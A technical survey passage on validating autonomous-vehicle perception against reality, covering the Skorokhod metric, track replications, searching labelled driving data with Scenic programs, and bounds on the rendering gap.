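They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which bounds how far two timed traces diverge in both value and time. Let x(t) and y(t) be the two traces, and let r be a retiming, which matches each moment t of x to a moment r(t) of y without changing the order of events. The distance is the smallest value, over all possible retimings, of

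max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

The distance is at most 1 if two cars follow the same path but one is a second late, or if they match except at one point, where they are 1 metre apart. A large distance therefore does not show whether the simulated car was in the wrong place or merely late.

This metric is meant to transfer guarantees from one trace to another. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) proved that traces that are close under it satisfy similar logical requirements. For example, suppose the trace is the distance between car and pedestrian, and the simulated and real traces differ by at most 1 under the metric. If the simulated distance never falls below 3.5 metres, the real one never falls below 2.5. Time limits in a requirement loosen in a similar way.

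| Track run | Real run against simulations | Simulations against one another |
|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 |

The study had no test S3, so that label is presumably a misprint.

Differences of 5 to 11 metres or seconds are far too large for a guarantee from simulation to hold on the track. If the real car can be 5 metres from its simulated position, it may be 5 metres closer to the pedestrian. The simulated distance would have to stay above 7.5 metres to guarantee 2.5 metres on the track, and none of the seven selected tests stayed above 6. Even closer agreement in these four runs would not have provided a guarantee. As Deshmukh and colleagues explain, comparing test runs gives only a lower bound on how far two systems can diverge, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

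The trajectories still looked similar. A second measure, dynamic time warping, averages the differences along the whole trajectory instead of taking the worst, and it gave values of only 0.9 to 1.4. Fremont and colleagues list several possible sources of the remaining gap:

- The car may have started from a different place, for instance because of a GPS error. In the new simulations, Apollo would not drive from the real starting position, so the researchers had to shift it slightly.
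- The simulator may have modelled the motion of the car or the pedestrian imperfectly. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly account for a slight uphill slope.
- The sensor data differed. The simulated LiDAR produced fewer points, and the camera images were synthetic.
- Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which affected its timing.

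The experiment does not show how much each of these contributed. The variation between identical simulations, however, must come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator, because LGSVL is deterministic. Even with every parameter and renderer setting fixed, one simulated run does not show whether a scene always fails or only sometimes does. The researchers suggest accounting for this variation when choosing tests, since failures that recur in repeated simulations are more likely to recur on the track.

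Another option is to check which measurements carry over from simulation to reality, instead of summarizing a whole run in one number. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a car that performs stunts. The real car reached 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation. Measurements of geometry carried over directly, but rates, such as how fast the car rotated, carried over only after a correction for speed.

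### Later replications

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers, called false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and false confidence comes from a real failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. To measure false confidence, researchers have to repeat on the track tests that the driving system passed in simulation. The table compares the GoMentum study with three more recent experiments.

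| Vehicle | Real failures where the simulator predicted failure | Real failures where the simulator predicted safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum (2020) | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Car on a closed road (2025) | 20 of 30 | no runs reported |
| Small car steered from camera images (2025) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Small car with LiDAR (2025) | no predicted failures | 4 of 16 |
| Small rover steered from camera images (2026) | 58 of 61 | 28 of 59 |

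The closed-road experiment is the only one of the three that used Scenic. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent dangerous situations, which their system turned into Scenic code. They recreated two of these on the track and ran each 15 times. In 11 runs of the first, the car reacted too late to a pedestrian who stepped out from a hidden position, and in 9 runs of the second, it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn. They call this definitive evidence that the scenarios identify physical risks. The scenarios are certainly hard for this car, but an engineer might have guessed that a pedestrian stepping out of hiding is dangerous, and without track runs of scenarios that caused no failure in simulation, nobody can tell how much the simulator helped to find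 the hard ones.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, added small patches of noise to a rover's camera images. They chose 60 patterns of patches, half of which had made the simulated rover leave its track, tried each once on the real rover, and compared each result with two simulated runs. The real rover failed in 95% of the cases where the simulator predicted failure, but also in almost half of the cases where it predicted safety. Some of these errors may be due to differences between the tracks, because the simulated one was a large oval and the real one had tighter turns. The 95% is also less impressive given that the real rover failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, or 72%.

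In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems on a model car and its digital twin. Some simulated failures did not recur on the real car, and some real failures did not appear in simulation. The camera-based system failed all five simulated runs on a course with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, but none of the real ones. In a different room, it passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones. The LiDAR-based system passed eight simulated runs on the first course but failed four of eight real ones. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed every run in both settings. Its real failures therefore came from perception errors that the simulated sensor data had not reproduced.

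This suggests that the GoMentum result may not extend to failures of perception, which depend most on the sensor data. A simulator's accuracy can also vary with the purpose it is used for. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six simulated drone failures recurred on a physical drone. These failures arose when the drone's software changed modes, so they did not depend on rendered images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, drove a real car among virtual vehicles at the University of Michigan's test track and saw crashes consistent with their simulations. But they gave the driving software the true positions of those vehicles, so their experiment did not test perception.

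Replaying recorded sensor data avoids the rendering problem, but it can't replace driving. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) found that image disturbances that had little effect when tested on recorded data could still make a full-size Volkswagen leave its lane.

Mixed reality is a compromise between simulation and a full track test. The vehicle drives on a real track with real sensors, and software inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data. In the small-car experiment, mixed reality produced the same number of failures as real obstacles in all six combinations of driving system and course. The vehicle cannot physically hit a virtual obstacle, but each run still needs a real vehicle and takes as long as driving the course. A tester would therefore use mixed reality to confirm a few selected scenes rather than to search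 through thousands.

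## Finding a program's scenes in real driving data

Each run at GoMentum took about two and a half person-hours, so engineers can repeat only a few simulated failures on a track. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking simulated failures against driving data that companies and universities have already collected. If a perception system fails on images rendered from a scenario program, and the rendering isn't to blame, it should also fail on real images of the same situation. The paper presents an algorithm that searches a labelled data set for images that match the program. An engineer can then run the system on those images and see whether it still fails.

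The algorithm compares the program with the labels, not with the images. A label must give the position, heading and type of each object, and the data set needs a map in the same coordinates. Because several sensors can share a label, one search can return both the camera image and the LiDAR scan from the same moment.

### When a label matches a program

The basic question is a membership query: does the labelled scene l lie in supp(P), the set of scenes that program P can generate? Taken literally, this test is too strict. A program may specify a car's colour when the label doesn't record it, and a real street usually contains objects that the program doesn't mention. Kim and colleagues therefore use a looser definition. A label l matches P if there are

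- a scene l′ in supp(P), and
- an assignment C that gives each object in l′ a different object in l,

such that each object in l′ agrees with its counterpart in l on every feature that both the program and the label describe.

They call C the object correspondence. Under this definition, a program for two cars at right angles matches an image that contains two such cars and a third nearby. To rule out extra objects, an engineer can also require C to use every object in the label.

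### A two-car example

The following program adapts an example from Kim, Shenoy and colleagues' 2021 preprint of the same paper to Scenic's current syntax.

```
param weather = Uniform('sunny', 'rainy')
param time = Range(22, 24)
ego = new Car on road
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (lead in intersection)
```

Suppose the label contains only positions, headings and types, so the first two lines are irrelevant. Suppose also that the algorithm has already chosen which labelled car is `ego` and which is `lead`.

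Scenic's compiler represents each feature as an expression tree, which shows how the program calculates that feature. The tree for the other car's position refers to the ego car's position and heading and to a random distance. The algorithm uses these references to order the features so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then queries an SMT solver once per feature. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values of a formula's variables make the formula true.

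1. **Ego position.** Let (eₓ, e_y) be the position in the program and (lₓ, l_y) the position in the label. The formula is On(road, eₓ, e_y) ∧ eₓ = lₓ ∧ e_y = l_y, where ∧ means "and". It has a solution if the labelled position is on the road. To express "on the road", the algorithm divides the road into triangles and requires the point to lie in one of them.
2. **Ego heading.** The algorithm replaces the tree for the ego position with the labelled position. It then checks whether the labelled heading equals the direction of the road there.
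3. **Other car's position.** The label doesn't contain the random distance, so the solver has to find a value d between 4 and 10 metres that puts the other car at its labelled position. If that car is 7 metres ahead, d = 7 works. If it is 15 metres ahead, no value works, and the algorithm rejects this assignment of cars without any further queries.
4. **Other car's heading.** The algorithm checks this in the same way.
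5. **Requirements.** Every feature now has its labelled value, so the algorithm only has to evaluate whether the other car is in an intersection.

The algorithm could put all of this into a single formula, but Kim and colleagues found such formulas too hard to solve beyond toy examples. Some features still have to share a formula. In another of their examples, the program places two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb, and the label doesn't record that spot. Each car's position might fit some spot even if no single spot fits both, so the solver has to check the two positions together.

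In step 2 of the two-car example, the ego car must face exactly along the road, and `ahead of` puts the other car directly in front of it. Real cars are rarely so well aligned, and a scene with a car half a degree off would not match. The programs in Kim and colleagues' experiment allow for this. Their program for four cars on a two-lane road, for instance, lets the ego car face up to 15° away from the road direction and lets the car ahead of it be up to 1 metre to either side.

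An engineer will often have to loosen a simulation program in this way before it matches any real scenes. The loosened program describes scenes that the original never generated, so the engineer should run it in the simulator too. Otherwise, the matching real images may show situations in which the system never failed in simulation.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Kim and colleagues prove that their algorithm answers "yes" if and only if the label matches the program. The theorem depends on several conditions:

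- **The solver must answer every query correctly.** The formulas contain trigonometric functions, and no algorithm can decide all formulas of this kind. The solver that Kim and colleagues used, dReal, can prove that a formula has no solution, but a positive answer means only that an approximate solution exists. A "no" from the algorithm is therefore more reliable than a "yes".
- **The program must use the supported part of Scenic.** This excludes imported Python libraries, three geometric operators, and requirements about features that the label lacks.
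- **No requirement may share an unlabelled random value with a feature.** A requirement about the random spot on the kerb would break this rule. Kim and colleagues say that the vast majority of the scenarios supplied with Scenic comply with it.

The theorem is about labels, so if a pedestrian's position is labeled incorrectly, the algorithm's answer can be correct for the label but wrong for the image.

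### The cost of assigning objects

The example assumed a known object correspondence, but normally the algorithm has to find one by trying the possibilities in turn. If a program has n cars and a label has m, there are

m × (m − 1) × … × (m − n + 1)

possible assignments. For four cars in the program and ten in the label, that is 5,040. The algorithm skips some of them by remembering partial assignments that failed. If a labelled car can't be the first car in the program, for instance, it never tries that pairing again.

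Kim and colleagues measured the algorithm's running time on artificial labels with 1 to 31 objects. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of objects when they supplied the correspondence, and exponentially when they didn't.

### A search through 700 images

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues randomly drew 700 Boston images from nuScenes, a public data set recorded by cars with cameras and other sensors. They first excluded images with more than four objects so that people could check the rest reliably. They wrote programs for five traffic situations and asked three people to search the same images for those situations by hand. An image counted as a human match only if all three selected it.

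| Situation | Human matches | Algorithm's matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the ego car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| 2. Two vehicles in an intersection, travelling at right angles to the ego car | 5 | 7 |
| 3. Ego car driving against traffic, with another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Four vehicles on a two-lane road, two in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Car cutting in from the lane to the right | 0 | 0 |

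The algorithm found every match that people had found, plus 20 more images. The researchers inspected these and found that 12 were correct and 8 were not. All 8 errors were in situation 1 and came from wrong labels, such as one that put a pedestrian in the intersection when the person was on the pavement nearby. About one in seven of the algorithm's matches for that situation was false.

Wrong labels could also make the algorithm miss images, but this probably happened rarely. The three people agreed on 49 (80%) of the 61 correct images the algorithm found. If the algorithm had missed two matching images and the people had the same 80% chance of finding each, they would have had only a 4% chance of overlooking both. This evidence covers only simple images, because the experiment left out crowded streets.

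The search was no faster than a person. The algorithm needed between 7 and 40 minutes per situation, so all five took at least 68 minutes, while a person needed about an hour. But nobody has to watch the algorithm work, and an engineer can split a large data set between many computers.

### Whether the failures persist

Kim and colleagues did not run a detector on the matching images, a step they call straightforward once the search is complete. They also don't say that any of the five situations had caused a failure in simulation. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a program's scenes in real data, but not that any simulated failure also occurs there. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, warn that including real-world content does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

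Running a detector on the matches would be easier than interpreting the results, partly because there may be few matches. If a detector fails on 57% of a program's rendered scenes and the search finds only two real matches, as in situation 4, the detector would still get both images right 18% of the time even if it also failed on 57% of such scenes in reality. With the 50 correct matches for situation 1, an engineer could estimate the failure rate to within about 14 percentage points, or less precisely if several images came from the same drive. The engineer would also need the detector's failure rate on other real images, because a detector that fails on everything can't be used to learn about the program.

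The definition of a match also ignores probability. A scene matches if the program can generate it, however rarely, so the real matches may come from the kinds of scenes that the system handles well. In Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues' traffic island program, for instance, SqueezeDet failed mainly on close cars. If the cars in most real matches were 12 to 20 metres away, the detector might do well on them even if it also struggled with close cars in real images. The rule that predicted these failures could be added to the program to limit the search to close cars, but it also specified a car model and a map area that exist only in the game, so no real scene could match it in full.

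Normal distributions cause the most extreme form of this problem. One of Kim and colleagues' test programs places a car to the left of another at a distance with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1. A simulator will practically never draw 3 metres, but the search treats a normally distributed value as unrestricted, so it would accept 3 metres or 30. Adding `mutate` to a program would have a similar effect on positions and headings. To allow for inaccurate labels, an engineer should therefore use noise with fixed limits.

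A detector may also fail on the rendered and real images for different reasons. Safaei and colleagues warn that matching outputs can be based on different evidence.

Staging a scene, as Sorokin and Friedl did with car interiors, allows a closer comparison than searching for one, because each real image has a specific rendered counterpart. A search only finds real images from the same set of scenes as the rendered ones, but it needs no actors or props and can cover situations too dangerous to stage.

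### Searching videos

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search from single images to videos, which can show a sequence of events, such as a car braking and then turning. Shanker's 2024 master's thesis of the same title had translated the program into a hierarchical state machine. A state machine consists of states and conditions for moving between them, and in a hierarchical one, a state can contain another machine. Shanker then used bounded model checking to check whether the machine can produce the sequence in the video's labels within a limited number of steps. The 2025 version keeps the state machines but works through the labels one step at a time.

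A video's label lists each object's position and other observed features at every time step, along with a set of behaviours the object may be performing, such as following its lane or turning left. The video matches if the program's objects can be paired with objects in the video so that, over some stretch of m consecutive steps, the first step matches the program's starting scene and each object's observed behaviour at every step is one the program allows in the observed situation. The 2022 algorithm checks the match with the starting scene.

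To check the second condition, the algorithm translates each object's behaviour into a hierarchical state machine. A `try` block with an interrupt becomes a machine with a "try" state and an "interrupt" state, each containing the machine for its own instructions. The innermost states are simple behaviours, such as "follow lane".

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows its lane and changes lanes when a stationary car is closer than `Range(1, 15)` metres. Their invented video has five steps:

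| Step | Distance | Behaviour the program allows | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |
| 2 | 10 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 m | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 m | follow or change lane | follow lane |

At 20 metres, no possible threshold triggers a lane change. At 14 metres or less, the random threshold can be above or below the actual distance, so both behaviours are possible. The algorithm tracks every state that the machine could be in and deletes those that don't fit the observation. If no state remains for some object, that stretch of video doesn't match. Here, every object always has at least one state left, so the video matches. The algorithm had first tried the opposite assignment and rejected it, because the program doesn't allow the ego car to stand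 still.

The algorithm supports most of Scenic's geometry, but only four types of statement: `require`, `do`, `do … until`, and `try` with interrupts. It doesn't let a program store values in variables, so whether a machine changes state depends only on the current observation. A program therefore can't describe a driver who picks a safety distance once and keeps to it. It also can't use a `while` loop to make a car wait, although `do … until` can often express the same thing. Within these limits, Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "yes" if and only if the video matches the program for m consecutive steps. The proof assumes that the translation into state machines is accurate.

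An experiment compared the algorithm with two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on four traffic situations, using five nuScenes videos for each. The models had to determine whether a video contained the situation for at least half its length and identify the objects involved.

| Situation | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to avoid a stationary car | 40% | 20% | 100% |
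| Waiting for an oncoming car, then turning left | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Passing a pedestrian in the lane | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Yielding, then turning right | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Average running time | 6.33 s | 41.19 s | 0.06 s |

The algorithm's lead over GPT-4o is only four videos out of 20 and could easily be due to chance. Both models are also several generations old. The difference in speed is clearer, but the algorithm worked from labels, while the models had to interpret the video. People had labelled the objects in nuScenes, and a separate neural network had classified their behaviour before the search. That network caused the algorithm's errors in the two turning situations. In one video, it labelled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when the car simply turned left.

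On artificial data, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the video's length but exponentially with the number of objects. With eight objects there are up to 40,320 assignments, and the search exceeded its 10-second limit. As in 2022, Kim and colleagues did not run a perception system on the matching videos.

### Features that the labels leave out

The nuScenes labels in the 2022 experiment contained only positions, headings and types. If a program specifies rain at midnight, a search of such labels ignores both conditions and also returns dry daytime images. This can mislead an engineer investigating a failure that depends on the weather or the light, as most of TaxiNet's failures did. Most of the matches would lack the conditions that cause the failure, so the system would do well on them, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the simulator caused the failure.

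Someone has to add the missing features, as Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) did in *RefAV* by labelling weather and lighting by hand for part of Argoverse 2, another public driving data set. They chose it over nuScenes because it records the positions of objects ten times a second instead of twice. A car at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres between nuScenes labels, so the labels are too far apart to follow a quick manoeuvre closely.

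RefAV is a benchmark of 10,000 searches, each described in English. Davidson and colleagues found that off-the-shelf vision-language models did poorly on it. In their own method, a language model turns the description into a short program that searches the recorded movements of the objects. In the 2026 competition on this benchmark, that method scored 26.27 out of 100 and the winner scored 38.50 on the main measure, which rewards finding the right objects at the right times.

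*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the third-placed entry, which scored 36.38. Its search programs can call functions that query a vision-language model about features missing from the movement data, such as weather, colour, traffic lights and whether one object hides another. Adding these functions and making the existing ones more robust raised the score on the validation set from 24.04 to 31.46, the largest gain from any part of the system. The team made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the visual functions contributed.

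Vision-language models can also remove false matches. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check the images for each result and discard the result if the described event isn't there. A check like this might have caught the pedestrians on the pavement in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

When a search starts from an English description, a language model has to translate the description into a program, and it may write the wrong one. Davidson and colleagues often saw such models reverse a relationship, for example by searching for a car in front of a bicycle instead of a bicycle in front of a car. Scenic searches avoid this problem because the program that generated the simulated scenes also defines the search. An engineer may still have to loosen that program.

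### When the search finds nothing

The search for a car cutting in found no matches, and the three people found none either. Kim and colleagues interpret an empty result as a sign that the data set lacks the scenario and that developers should collect more examples. Finding such gaps is a good use of the method, especially if a perception system failed on the missing scenario in simulation.

An empty result leaves open whether the simulated failure also happens on real data, because there were no matching real images to test the system on. It also doesn't show that the situation is very rare. If 700 randomly chosen images contain no example, the situation could still occur in up to 0.43% of such images (at 95% confidence), or 4,300 in a million.

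A search may also find nothing because the program requires cars to face exactly along the road, or because it uses coordinates from a different map. The GoMentum program fixed the starting positions at one intersection, so it could never match an image from Boston. An engineer should loosen the program and search again before sending out cars to collect more data.

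## How rendered images differ from camera images

The rendering gap is the difference between a system's behaviour on rendered images of a scene and its behaviour on real images of the same scene. For example, a detector may fail on the rendered images but succeed on the real ones. An unrealistic sky does not contribute to the gap if the detector ignores the sky, while a slightly wrong road texture may contribute a lot.

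### Where the differences come from

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, lists five ways synthetic data differs from real data: object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition. A scenario program controls scene composition and some environmental conditions. The remaining differences fall into four groups.

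Rendered images can lack content that camera images would show, because a renderer can draw only what its library contains. *DrivIng* (2026) describes a CARLA copy of an 18-kilometre route, with more than 1,200 handmade buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. The copy can replay recorded traffic frame by frame, but it replaces each real vehicle with the CARLA model of the same class that is closest in size. *DrivIng* names this finite set of models as a remaining limit on visual fidelity. Similarly, a scenario program cannot add dirt on a lens or glare on a windscreen if the simulator cannot draw them.

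The second is light and materials. An object with the right shape can still reflect light wrongly. *REAP* (2026) attributes a noticeable visual gap to CARLA's conventional 3D models. More careful modelling by hand is expensive, and according to *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025), the results can still be told apart from real sensor data. TaxiNet's trouble with the plane's shadow shows that such details can determine whether a system fails.

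The third difference is in the sensor model. CARLA can simulate an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of capturing whole images at fixed intervals. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor* (2025) found that detectors trained only on the simulated events did poorly on real ones, and that adding even small amounts of real data improved them markedly.

The fourth consists of variables that the program never names, so the renderer's defaults or the map determine them. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates real intersections in CARLA and reports similarity scores of 91% for lanes and 92% for vehicles, but only 50% for the surrounding buildings. A typical program for an intersection specifies the vehicles and their lanes but not the buildings.

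### A bound with two terms

Visible differences do not show how far a test result is wrong. For that, let p be the distribution of scenes in reality and q the distribution that the program defines. Let r(s) be the system's failure rate on real images of scene s, and g(s) its failure rate on rendered images of s. These are rates because many different images can show the same s. The overall failure rates are

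F_real = Σ p(s) r(s) and F_sim = Σ q(s) g(s),

with integrals in place of sums for continuous parameters. Adding and subtracting Σ p(s) g(s) gives

F_real − F_sim = Σ p(s) [r(s) − g(s)] + Σ [p(s) − q(s)] g(s).

The size of the first sum is at most the average of |r(s) − g(s)| under p. In the second sum, g(s) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest if g(s) is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance,

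TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of scenes. Therefore

|F_real − F_sim| ≤ TV(p, q) + average under p of |r(s) − g(s)|.

The program controls only the first term. Suppose it rains in 20% of real scenes but in 10% of the program's scenes, and the two distributions are otherwise the same. The failure rates below are invented.

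| | Dry | Rain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real scenes | 80% | 20% | |
| Share of the program's scenes | 90% | 10% | |
| Failure rate on real images | 2% | 50% | 11.6% |
| Failure rate on rendered images | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |

The total variation distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and the average disagreement is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bound on the difference is 14 percentage points, and the actual difference is 6.8. Correcting the share of rain to 20% raises the simulated failure rate to 7.6%. The remaining 4 points arise because the rendered rain is too easy.

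An engineer could also make the totals match by raising the share of rain to about 34%. The simulated failure rate would then be 11.6%, but the program would generate rain too often and the renderer would still depict it inaccurately.

A detector can have the same overall failure rate on rendered and real images but fail in different conditions, even when the scenario program generates each condition at its real frequency. Suppose 20% of scenes are rainy, and the detector fails on 5% of real dry scenes and 30% of real rainy ones. On rendered images, it fails on 12.5% of dry scenes and no rainy ones. The overall failure rate is 10% in both cases, but the rates within each condition differ by an average of 12 percentage points, weighted by how common the condition is. An engineer who trusted the simulator would work on dry scenes, although most real failures happen in rain.

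*Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* (Wild, Becker and colleagues) cites an experiment with real and synthetic data from German and US maps. Differences between training and test data in features such as lane width harmed object detection more than a lack of visual realism did. Lane width is a semantic parameter, so an engineer can correct it without changing the renderer.

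Adding variables to the description s can move a difference from the second term to the first. If s omits car colour and the renderer draws too few white cars, the error is part of r(s) − g(s). Once s includes colour, the same error is a difference between p and q, which the engineer can correct with better statistics on car colour.

The bound is uninformative when a program fixes a value exactly. If a program points every car exactly along the road, it generates scenes that practically never occur in reality, so TV(p, q) is 1 and the bound allows any difference. To get a useful figure, an engineer must group the values, for example into headings within 5° of the road and all others. Differences within a group then count towards the second term. The engineer also needs an estimate of p, which is easier to obtain for rain than for the distance between two cars at a junction.

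### What matched tests measure

Estimating the second term requires real and rendered versions of the same scene. Most research on the reality gap provides little such evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed report more than one type of measurement, such as sensor similarity and driving behaviour.

Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2025 experiments with a model car are an exception. Besides the real, simulated and mixed-reality runs described earlier, they included runs in which the real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. The table shows failed runs.

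| System and course | Real | Real car, simulated sensors | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera, different room | 3 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |
| LiDAR, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

On the bend, the camera-based system failed whenever its images were simulated, even when the car's motion was real, so the images were the problem. The researchers had trained the system on real photographs, which looked quite different from the simulator's images. On the structural similarity index, where identical images score 1, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The second score is high partly because most of a mixed-reality image is real.

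If the three camera courses have equal weight, the failure rate is one third both in reality and in simulation. But the real and simulated results are opposite on two of the three courses, so the average disagreement is two thirds. The test used only three courses, a small car and a simulator with plain graphics, so it cannot establish the typical size of the gap. It does show that the cancellation in the rain example can happen in practice.

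In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recreated drives in full-size traffic through two South Korean districts. Their simulator already contained the roads and buildings, and they replaced each vehicle with a similar one from its library. They then took three detectors trained on real images and ran them on about 6,000 held-out frames and their simulated counterparts. The scores are mean average precision, out of 100. The last column shows results after a neural network made the simulated frames look more realistic.

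| Detector | Real frames | Rendered frames | Translated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |

The detectors lost between 42% and 53% of their score on the rendered frames. Some of this loss is unrelated to appearance. Lim and colleagues compared each detection with the vehicle's position in the real recording, but the corners of the simulated vehicles were on average 57 centimetres away from those of the real ones, so a detector could locate a simulated car perfectly and still lose points. *C-DFF* (2026) similarly warns that, in comparisons of the evidence a network uses, poor alignment between paired images inflates the measured distance. Scoring the rendered frames against the simulator's labels would have separated the effect of appearance from that of misalignment.

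The BMW prototype that Sorokin and Friedl tested inside a car did much better, with 89% agreement, or an average disagreement of about 11 points. A renderer can therefore be adequate for one system and task but poor for another.

Safaei and colleagues examined whether networks also use the same evidence in both kinds of image. They made synthetic counterparts of 96 photographs from the driving data set KITTI, using ten image generators trained to imitate a rendered copy of the same drives. Even with the generator that imitated the renders most closely, the area that one network marked as drivable in the synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average with the area it marked in the photographs.

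For each image, the researchers also searched for a small change that would shift a network's output by a fixed amount, and recorded where in the image the change was. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (15%), the images and outputs ranked among the better matches, but the locations of these changes ranked among the worse ones. This percentage is not an absolute error rate, because the rule ranks cases against one another. A more informative check on 60 further pairs found almost no correlation (between −0.07 and −0.02) between how closely the outputs agreed and how far apart the changes were.

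The two-term bound does not account for such differences because it covers only failures, but they matter when an engineer extrapolates beyond the tested images. If a network finds the road by its lane markings in photographs and by its texture in renders, its outputs may agree on every tested pair but diverge on a road with worn markings.

### Using pairs to correct a simulated failure rate

Matched pairs can also correct a biased simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, consider n scenes with both a real and a simulated result, and k further scenes with only a simulated one. They estimate the real average as

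(mean real result) + β × (mean of the k extra simulated results − mean of the n paired simulated results).

With the best value of β, the variance of this estimate is 1 − ρ²k/(k + n) times the variance from the n real tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across scenes. With ρ = 0.9 and very many simulations, the factor is 0.19, so 19 pairs give about the same variance as 100 real tests alone. With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.91, so the simulations reduce the variance by only 9%.

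Simulator scores that are too good by the same amount in every scene are not a problem here, because they still correlate perfectly with real-world scores. Errors that vary from scene to scene reduce the correlation, which is another reason to compare results scene by scene.

The method assumes that the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the real ones. A scenario program with the wrong frequencies breaks this assumption. In the rain example with β = 1, a program with 10% rain would make the estimate 2.8 points too low, and running more simulations would not correct the error. The engineer first has to correct the program or reweight its scenes.

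### Reconstructed scenes

One way to shrink the second term is to build the simulated world from recordings, as the researchers at GoMentum did with their LiDAR scans and photographs. *R-CARLA* (2025), which presents a simulator for autonomous racing, reports that its maps made from real data and its sensor simulation together reduced the gap between simulation and reality by 81%.

Many researchers now use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged, coloured 3D blobs. Software adjusts the blobs' position, shape, colour and opacity until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the photographs. *Real2Sim* (2026) applies this to two sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset and renders more than 28 images per second. The rendered images closely match the recordings, including the shadows. However, the frames shown in the paper from the first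 sequence were also used to fit the blobs, so the match is weak evidence about views that the camera never recorded.

When a scenario program moves the ego car off the recorded route, it requires images from positions where the original camera never was. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* gives the example of checking that a car now drives around an obstacle instead of slowing down, which requires images from the side of the recorded route. If the original camera never saw the far side of a parked van, the software has no image data to fit there.

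The labels remain fairly reliable. *Real2Sim* models moving objects separately from the background, so an engineer can move a car and its label together. The label is as accurate as the measured position of the car in the original recording. The light is harder to change because a scene recorded on a sunny afternoon contains that afternoon's shadows and reflections. Setting `param time = 0` in the program will not turn it into a night scene unless another model relights it.

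Reconstruction also limits the program to recorded places, which suits railways better than cars. Wild and colleagues propose recording the whole line on which a train will run and using the recording as the fixed part of every scene. A constraint solver would then add the moving parts, such as a vehicle blocking a level crossing. The renderer would no longer have to generate most of the background for that line, but they have not yet tested the idea.

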